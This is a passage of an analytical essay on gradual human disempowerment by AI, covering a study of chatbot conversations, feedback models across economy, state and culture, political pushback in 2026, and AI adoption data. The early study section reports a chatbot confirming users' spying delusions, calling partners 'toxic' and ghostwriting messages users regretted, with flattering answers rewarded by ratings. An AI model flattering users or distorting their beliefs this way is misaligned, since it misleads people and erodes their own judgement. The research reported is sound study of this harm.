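Culture also changes in private, as people talk with friends, parents or a priest to work out what is true and how to behave. Many now have some of these conversations with a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how this might weaken people's judgement by analysing 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's public Claude website from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

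The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their view. Neither asking for advice nor losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, is disempowering in itself.

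A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm. An AI model rated three kinds of distortion in each conversation, from none to severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret.

| What AI could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
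| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None detected |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many parts of life, to the AI | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

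In the worst cases, the chatbot usually agreed with false beliefs that users already held rather than inventing new ones. Users who suspected that someone was spying on them asked whether they were crazy, and the chatbot treated technical glitches as proof of spying. In other conversations, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote complete romantic messages for users, with instructions on when to send them. Some users sent the messages and regretted it, writing, "It wasn't me."

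Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. If developers train chatbots on such ratings, flattering answers can spread because people like them in the moment, whether or not they help.

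Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would push chatbots in this direction. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used a preference model, which predicts the answers people would like, to choose among Claude's replies. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so training of this kind may not create the problem but can't be relied on to fix it.

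The study may miss a lot of harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice seldom go back to tell it. It may also raise false alarms. The AI's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many ratings could still be wrong. The study covers only Claude and looks at single conversations instead of following people over months. It also doesn't compare the chatbot with other sources of advice, such as internet forums, which might have encouraged a lonely person's false suspicion even more strongly.

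In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed, people had begun to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

Even if severe cases stay rare, small influences could add up. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more productive but their members let AI make many of the value judgements, more of society's work could reflect values that no team member chose.

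### Reasons to expect less harm

New media have often caused alarm. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates tells a story in which writing weakens people's memories, and 18th-century critics thought novels would corrupt young readers. Societies adapted, and few people would now give up either. Kulveit and colleagues reply that books and television carried ideas between people, whereas AI can also produce ideas, choose among them and hold a conversation about them. The difference is real, but it matters most if AI does these things without much human direction. Someone who asks AI to polish a letter is still using it as a tool.

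People may also pay more for human-made work as AI work becomes abundant, as they do for handmade furniture. The survey suggests some demand for it, but it is less clear whether artists could live on that demand. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all plays, so every play of an AI track leaves less for everyone else. One man in North Carolina collected more than $8 million in royalties by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs. A study for the music industry, cited by Deezer, estimates that nearly a quarter of creators' income will be at risk by 2028. Even artists who earned a good living in a niche might have little influence on the wider culture, which is the loss Kulveit and colleagues fear.

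People can also choose to limit or avoid AI. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 55 people with a chatbot refused to let it write any of their essay, and another 16 used it only lightly. The music store Bandcamp has banned AI-generated music, and Deezer plans a switch that removes it from search results, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Such choices could keep AI's share of culture well below what the technology allows.

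These choices depend on being able to identify AI work. Deezer says its detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. AI text is harder to detect. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. If buyers pay extra for human writing, people have a reason to cheat, and honest writers could also be punished because of unreliable detectors.

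Sahoo thinks individual choice is too weak a protection and proposes that citizens' assemblies set binding rules for AI in culture. Members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, and companies would need permission before launching new kinds of cultural AI. This would let people object before AI had changed their tastes. But a body that can block a new kind of storytelling or companionship can also suppress art it dislikes, and a government could misuse that power.

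Choice protects people least when they enjoy the influence. A listener may be glad to filter out AI songs, but few people look for a chatbot that agrees with them less. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers train chatbots on how people fare in the long run, as well as on whether they liked an answer at the time. But a company that did so might lose customers to a rival whose chatbot kept telling them they were right.

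## How losses in one part of society spread, and what pushes back

People usually rely on one part of society to correct another. Voters restrain companies, journalists expose ministers, and customers abandon brands they despise. Similarly, if a company would lose customers by making its chatbot less flattering, a government could require every company to make the same change. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these corrections would keep working if AI reduced people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. Their critics expect people to push back harder as they lose more influence.

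### Two ideas of balance

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a society can be fair without being equal, as long as inequality in one sphere of life doesn't carry over into the others. When one citizen beats another to political office, the two become unequal in politics, but Walzer objects only if the office also brings the winner better medical care, better schools for their children or business opportunities. He calls it tyranny when one good brings advantage in every sphere. He would prevent this by blocking some exchanges, such as the sale of votes.

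Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy?*, applies this idea to technology companies. In April 2020, Apple and Google announced software for apps that warn people who have been near someone with COVID-19. Many privacy experts praised it because it kept the data on people's phones, and governments including those of Germany, Italy and Japan said they would adopt it. Sharon accepts that the companies had a legitimate lead in digital technology, but objects that this lead gave them a say in medicine and public policy, though nobody had elected them. Their influence could also crowd out health experts and make governments dependent on the companies. This was a mild case, since governments could reject the software.

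Walzer's worry applies unusually well to AI, because the same model can help run a company, draft a law and write a song. Whoever led in AI could gain an advantage in every sphere without having to buy it. A law can ban the sale of votes, but it can't easily stop people from using the same model to write both advertisements and legislation.

Walzer's theory has weaknesses as an account of justice. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, objects that the separate spheres are too weak a foundation, and that Walzer relies on shared beliefs without saying how to settle disagreements. People who disagree about whether medical care is a right or a product won't agree on when a company has intruded on another sphere. But they can still ask whether success in one sphere is turning into power in the others, which is the part of the theory that matters here.

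In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and in balance. A weak state can't protect people from one another, and a strong one oppresses them if they aren't organised. To stay in the corridor between these extremes, each side has to keep growing to match the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu says that democracy and liberty "don't originate from checks and balances or from clever institutional design". In his view, they last only as long as people mobilise to defend them. If he is right, a constitutional limit on how a government uses AI would hold only while citizens could still organise to enforce it.

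*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models the idea as a mathematical game. An elite controls the state and builds its capacity to tax and enforce laws, while citizens build their capacity to organise. Both kinds of capacity make the country more productive, and each helps the side that holds it in the contest over who decides. Capacity is hard to build at first and gets easier beyond a certain threshold, so a side that falls far behind struggles to catch up.

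The game has three long-run outcomes. If the elite starts well ahead, the state becomes despotic, as Prussia's did. If society starts well ahead, hardly any state develops, as in Montenegro before the 20th century. If they start roughly level, both keep building their strength, as in Switzerland. A small difference at the start can decide which outcome a country reaches. Balanced countries end up with the most capable states, because an elite that already dominates society has less reason to keep investing.

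The same shock can therefore help one country and harm another. AI that made officials much better at collecting taxes might move a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it, towards despotism. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the danger of a despotic state on one side of the corridor and an absent state on the other.

It is hard to tell how close a country is to either edge of the corridor. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score countries on the power of the state and of civil society. But one model's notes on Britain in the 1830s cite Acemoglu and Robinson's own reading of the period, so the scores are not an independent test of their theory.

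### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between domains don't inherently favour people. Lobbying, advertising and regulation give influence to whoever uses them. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

AI could strengthen a similar loop. A company that replaces staff with AI can spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules and on making the public more comfortable with automation. Looser rules let it automate more, which leaves it more money to spend on influence. Most of the largest social media sites also belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI, so some of the public debate about AI would take place on platforms owned by its developers.

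Money had a good deal of political influence before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, comparing what different groups of Americans wanted with what the government did. When a majority of citizens disagreed with rich people or organised interests, the majority generally lost. But the groups often wanted the same things, so ordinary citizens still got much of what they wanted.

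Attempts to repair one domain can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this makes up for lost wages, but citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They see the same problem if a government protects culture by deciding what AI may publish, because it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would leave it more exposed to any influence AI had on public opinion.

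This argument is useful for finding hidden drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the repairs would fail. People who receive an income from a government they can vote out are much safer than people with no income. Giving the state this extra power becomes dangerous if it is already becoming less accountable.

Sahoo thinks the spiral would start in culture, because people form the values they use to govern everything else there. Distorted values would produce bad politics, then weak regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which would distort values further. As evidence, he says social media's recommendation algorithms radicalised politics and shifted elections within a decade, although researchers disagree about how large those effects were. In his paper on short-sighted government, however, Sahoo describes losses in the economy and politics building up together. If the spiral can start in any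 domain, culture needs protection but isn't uniquely important.

In the worst case, AI would concentrate the economy, break democratic institutions and make people less productive. Carvalho finds the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies. That history shows how badly losses can compound, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI would cause such losses, because the colonisers were people who used force.

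Self-reinforcing loops have broken before. England's landed aristocracy had wealth, political power and social prestige, and each helped to secure the others. Yet it lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, because the entrepreneurs' wealth grew faster than rents from land. This is a reason to doubt that any group can entrench itself forever. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the case as a warning, since people who own capital today could lose out to faster-growing AI in the same way.

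### A model with three domains

How far a loss spreads depends on how much of it each domain passes on. The following model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. In every round, each domain passes a fraction *p* of its latest loss to each of the other two. If *p* is 0.3, the state and culture lose 3 points each in the next round, or 6 in total. The following rounds add 3.6 points, then 2.16, and so on. The total loss levels off at 25 points, 2.5 times the initial loss.

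If *p* is 0.5, the first 10 points lost cause a loss of 10 more, which causes another 10, and so on until people have no influence left.

Now suppose that each domain also corrects a fraction *r* of its own latest loss in every round, as when a wave of layoffs leads to a new labour law. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, each round adds only 80% as much as the one before, and the total settles at 50 points, five times the original loss. In general:

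total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − 2*p* + *r*)

The formula works as long as 2*p* − *r* is below 1. Above that, the loss grows faster every round.

| Passed to each other domain (*p*) | Corrected by each domain (*r*) | Total from a first loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never settles |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 25 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 8.3 |

Small changes in *p* have large effects near the threshold. Without any correction, raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles the final loss, and raising it to 0.5 lets the loss grow without limit. In the last row, *p* is negative, so a loss in one domain leads to a gain in the others. This could happen if people who had lost their jobs organised and won more influence over the government.

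Among other simplifications, the model makes every link equally strong and lets corrections work as fast as losses spread, although passing a law can take years. It also follows only a single loss, while AI that kept improving would cause a new one every round. With *p* at 0.3, people would eventually lose 25 points for each new 10-point loss.

Nobody has measured *p* or *r* for a real society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for early signs, such as AI's share of the work in lobbying and financial regulation. They expect losses to spread easily and corrections to weaken as institutions need people less. Their critics dispute the size of *p* and *r*, and sometimes whether *p* is positive.

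### What the scenarios may leave out

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) gives the fullest version of this criticism. It objects that in both the gradual disempowerment argument and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, feedback only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster with hardly anyone resisting. Jedlička blames technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

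Jedlička names several social processes that could change how displacement unfolds. One is interpretation, in which people act on what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to. Similarly, voters may punish AI companies for layoffs that AI didn't cause. But beliefs can also speed up displacement, as when students avoid a field because they expect AI to take it over.

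Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to AI. He thinks workers may be better placed to resist than they were in earlier waves of automation, because many of those affected are highly skilled professionals. Early examples of resistance include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on its use.

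Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call lock-in. Britain's Parliament settled a costly dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty others. Decisions about AI, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, could last just as long. Lock-in doesn't necessarily protect people, though. A country could lock in a rule that only people may serve as judges, but it could also lock in courts that can't work without AI.

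Differences between countries make a single worldwide outcome less likely. Jedlička expects the European Union's tradition of protecting workers to soften the effect of job losses. China's Communist Party can control how AI spreads and what people say about it, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

The last process is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened. Someone whose AI carer watches and corrects them all day may come to resent AI in general. Others will become attached to it. In a study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with such companions might defend them against any restriction.

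Jedlička is right that the scenarios include little about how resistance grows, but he overstates how far they ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that pressure from several domains would make this difficult. Several of the processes on Jedlička's list could also strengthen AI's position. He accepts that he has not worked out when each one would prevail, and claims only to widen the range of plausible futures. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed loss of human influence seem less likely, but it does not show that people would keep their influence.

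### The Luddites and the factory workers

Jedlička's main historical evidence is machine-breaking, which shows that disruptive technology has provoked revolts before. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machines that threatened their livelihoods. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers broke threshing machines.

The revolts had mixed results. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry continued to mechanise. The farm labourers did better. In their standard account of the Swing Riots, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička says that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived.

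Slower, organised campaigns achieved more. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) quotes Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson, who argue that people in early industrial societies challenged the elite's choices about technology and working conditions and forced a fairer sharing of the gains. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, for example, limited child labour and set up an inspectorate to enforce the limits. The Act gave the state new powers while protecting workers, much as the Red Queen effect predicts.

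Factory owners in the 19th century needed workers, so workers could strike. Workers displaced by AI might be able to protest as the Luddites did, but without the bargaining power that later generations used to win better terms. This is the most serious problem with taking reassurance from the 19th century. It isn't decisive, because Parliament also protected children, who had almost no bargaining power of their own. Reformers and adult workers campaigned for them, the workers partly in the hope of shortening their own hours. People who had lost their economic power would likewise need allies who still had some.

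### Pushback in 2026

Some of the resistance in 2026 came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In Jedlička's two-bloc scheme, most of the signatories would count as loyalists, since the industry pays their salaries. They have unusual leverage, but only while the companies need their work.

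Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposes laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

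AI also became an issue in that month's midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the publication Transformer, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. In this election, at least, the industry's money did not bring it the political power that the loop from economy to state predicts. But Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the Democrats' victory was not a verdict on AI.

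Public concern about AI had not yet led to federal legislation by early December. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and strong AI legislation would still need President Trump's signature. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Companies are also helping to write the rules that would restrain them. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated a draft AI bill in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The same proposal can look like a check on the industry or like another use of its influence. A fair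 test would be whether it would burden its supporters, as a compulsory wait between models would burden Anthropic, and whether it would burden their smaller rivals even more.

Checks can also interfere with one another. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Antitrust law is meant to protect customers from powerful companies, but here it could discourage those companies from slowing down together.

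These events show that corrections do happen, but not yet how strong they are, because people have so far changed what politicians and executives say more than what companies build. Mathematicians had the same difficulty with the Leiden Declaration.

### Whether competition defeats resistance

Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition eventually removes those who resist. A country that limits AI may preserve its citizens' influence at home but fall behind abroad, until the most powerful economies are the ones whose people have the least say. Limits on AI also give up some of its benefits, and the larger those benefits are, the more anyone can gain by evading the limits. The researchers therefore expect most limits to be only stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

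Some research on states supports this view. MacInnes et al., quoted by Kulveit et al., conclude that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that seems beneficial can then leave people worse off if it favors less equal kinds of state.

How long a country can keep limiting AI depends on how much growth it gives up by doing so. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. If the one that limits AI grows by 4% a year and the other by 6%, the other's economy will be twice as large after about 36 years. If the other grows by 18% a year, as in the AGI scenarios of Korinek and Suh, its economy will be twice as large after five and a half years. A country could live with the slower divergence for a generation, and plenty of countries trade peacefully with much larger neighbours. But if its rival grew by 18% a year, it would soon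 be unable to match that rival's army or computing power.

Competition usually threatens a country's survival less than a company's. A country with slow growth doesn't go bankrupt and disappear, and it can tax imports from places with looser rules. Many rich countries ban child labour even though some of their trading partners do not. The argument is therefore strongest for companies in the same market and for military rivals, and weaker for a country with reliable allies.

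Acemoglu and Robinson also give a reason why competition might favour free societies. In their model, countries where citizens can resist the elite end up with more capable states than despotic countries do. If this still held with advanced AI, keeping people powerful could be an advantage. But part of that advantage comes from organised citizens making a country more productive, and that part would shrink if AI did the producing. Whether competition would favour free societies therefore depends, like the rest of the gradual disempowerment argument, on how much a successful society still needs its people.

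International agreement could remove the advantage of not resisting displacement by AI, but progress so far is modest. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web.

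### The social singularity

Writers on AI often use "singularity" for a point at which machines improve so quickly that they transform society. Jedlička distinguishes this technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves caused by the expectation that the technological one is coming. The response would have to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone would not count.

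A social singularity could therefore come first and prevent the technological one. A forecast that AI will soon overtake everyone might frighten people into stopping its development, which would make the forecast false. Expectations could also bring advanced AI sooner, for example if two governments raced to build it because each believed the other was about to. Or people might ignore the warnings. Jedlička doesn't claim to know which is most likely, and he adds that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

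Upheavals of this kind are hard to predict, even for the people who take part in them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, offered an explanation in 1978. In his example, 100 people are in a square. The first will riot whatever happens, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the first riots alone. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, so nobody could have told them apart with an opinion poll.

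This helps explain why a society might appear to accept AI for years and then turn against it quickly. It also makes the social singularity hard to use as a forecast, because Jedlička gives no way to recognise one in advance. The events of 2026 fit part of the definition, since the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were responding largely to what they expected AI to do. The events would fit the other part only if that response changed the course of development.

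Societies have often corrected their mistakes, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by those who survived it. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. The timing of the unrest could then matter more than its size, because a revolt that began while police officers could still refuse orders would have a much better chance than one that began after AI had replaced them.

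## How fast displacement is happening

People have more time to organise, vote and change laws if AI takes over their work across decades rather than a few years. The best-known argument that this will take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity and the internet did, and they think people can keep control of it. They count both of those as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI will change little.

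### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that "AI progress" can mean. Invention produces new methods. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product, and diffusion is the wider change in habits, organisations and laws that lets its use grow. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example of each, in order: a language model, an AI code editor, people making simple apps with AI, and eventually extreme personalisation.

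Jobs and incomes change mainly in the last two stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. On this view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of how far the methods have come, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon a hospital or a bank will work differently.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes are dangerous. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check before use. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether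 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Laws such as US rules on medical devices and the European Union's AI Act reinforce this caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to answer the concern that reckless companies might overtake careful ones. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Their essay doesn't cover military AI, which is a large omission because military rivalry is one of the places where competition is most likely to override caution.

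Slow adoption also slows later improvement. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to test each version on real roads before they could risk a larger trial. Many organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, which AI can't learn by reading. Some knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies won't let anyone speed up at will.

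Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think that test scores make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards remembering facts, whereas much of a lawyer's work has no single right answer. Later evidence has weakened this part of the essay the most. The essay said that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing about three days of work for every day that its researchers did.

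### Electricity and the telephone exchange

The essay's main precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Buteau reports in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light and motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. The motors' share reached 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Yet growth in manufacturing productivity barely changed until 1919, then jumped to 5.3% a year, as Beger recounts in *The Installation Trap*.

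The delay came from the layout of the factories. A steam engine turned one central shaft, and belts carried the power from it to every machine. Most factory owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shaft. They gained much more once they gave machines their own motors and arranged the machines in the order of production. This change also required new skills, new ways of hiring and more freedom for workers.

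Telephone exchanges were slow to automate because the operators who connected calls by hand were involved in nearly everything else the American telephone company AT&T did. AEI's *To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies* cites research by Feigenbaum and Gross, who found that automation began only after the company and the new switches had been adapted to each other. Even then, automatic switching was worth its cost only in larger markets.

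These cases are good evidence that a workplace can stay badly arranged for years after a better machine arrives, but weaker evidence about how many years AI will need, because firms can use AI through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people still have to change their routines, however quickly the software arrives. With electricity, productivity was flat for two decades just before it surged, so flat statistics today would be consistent with either a long delay or the years before a sudden change.

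### Replies to the argument

AI might help a firm reorganize itself, which electric motors could not do for factories. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI could adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies required people to adapt the job to them. An agent could read a company's files, connect its old software and answer employees' questions about the new system. At OpenAI, agents already handle some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. This argument is strong for office work that leaves written records, but it applies little to tasks that the law reserves for licensed people.

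New firms might also replace old ones instead of waiting for them to change. A start-up that used AI from its first day would have no old routines to protect, and it could undercut established rivals or ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. So far, however, large companies have increased their lead in adopting AI. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) cites data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The gap in AI adoption between companies with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Small firms are not always new, but if new firms were already driving adoption, the gap would probably have shrunk.

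Other critics doubt that the "normal technology" view could turn out to be wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask why they should state a worldview that is "almost tautological". They answer that it contradicts the belief in superintelligence, which seems just as obvious to the people who hold it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their view seems compatible with AI becoming able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and that nobody would call such a technology normal. This is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't refute the claim about speed.

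The essay predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction may prove wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models already beat the median member of the public, and it projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The persuasion prediction is harder to test, because most experiments ask people only to state an opinion or give up a small sum.

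Data on use, output and employment are a better test of displacement than either prediction, because neither measures it directly. AI could replace many accountants without beating the best forecasters, or it could beat them and change few jobs.

### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because the surveys cover different groups of people. At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau's business survey, while about 41% of working-age people in a separate survey reported using generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). The figure was higher still in a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, where 78% of the American firms used some kind of AI (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026).

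Company size explains part of the difference. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI least. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Counting firms therefore understates AI's reach, just as counting farms understated the reach of tractors.

By December 2026, 25.0% of workplaces were using AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In computing and publishing, the share using AI was above 60%. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover every business function, so earlier figures are not comparable. But most of the recent rise came after that change, since *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) gives a range of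 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

Firms have also stopped overestimating how much their use of AI will grow. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed (2026). In December, the share was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. A year ago, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described business adoption as stagnating, but it no longer is.

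Surveys of individuals show that many people use AI but few use it constantly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) draws on a survey of American employees. The OECD's figures come from a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, and *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports on a European Central Bank survey.

| Survey | Who answered | Wider use | Daily use at work |
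|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Adults in most OECD and G20 countries | 60–75% at least occasionally, for any purpose | Under 10% |
| Gallup | US employees | 53% at least a few times a year at work | 16% |
| European Central Bank | Employed people in the eurozone | 44% at least weekly at work | About 18% |

The OECD's daily figure is probably lower because it covers adults in general, including some without jobs. Even by the highest figure, more than four in five workers don't use AI every day.

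Companies that use AI often make only shallow use of it, too. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small business owners who had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully built it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners are probably keener on new tools than most, so the gap between the two figures is more useful than either alone.

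### Profits, productivity and pay

Most companies report no effect from AI on their results so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. In the survey of 6,000 firms, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. That survey ended in January, so it doesn't cover the agents that companies adopted later in the year.

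US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and there is little sign of an AI boom in it. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, Axios reported, but partly because companies were spending so much on building AI, and constructing data centres adds to growth before anyone gets much use out of them.

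The fall in workers' share of US income looks like what models of automation predict. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times. This measure excludes self-employed earnings, which is partly why it is lower than the labour share of around 60% that economists often quote.

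AI is unlikely to explain much of that fall. The labour share was already dropping long before companies used language models, and firms that see no effect on productivity or staffing can hardly be replacing many workers. The AI boom could lower the labour share without displacing workers, by bringing very high profits to the companies that sell chips and computing power.

### Jobs

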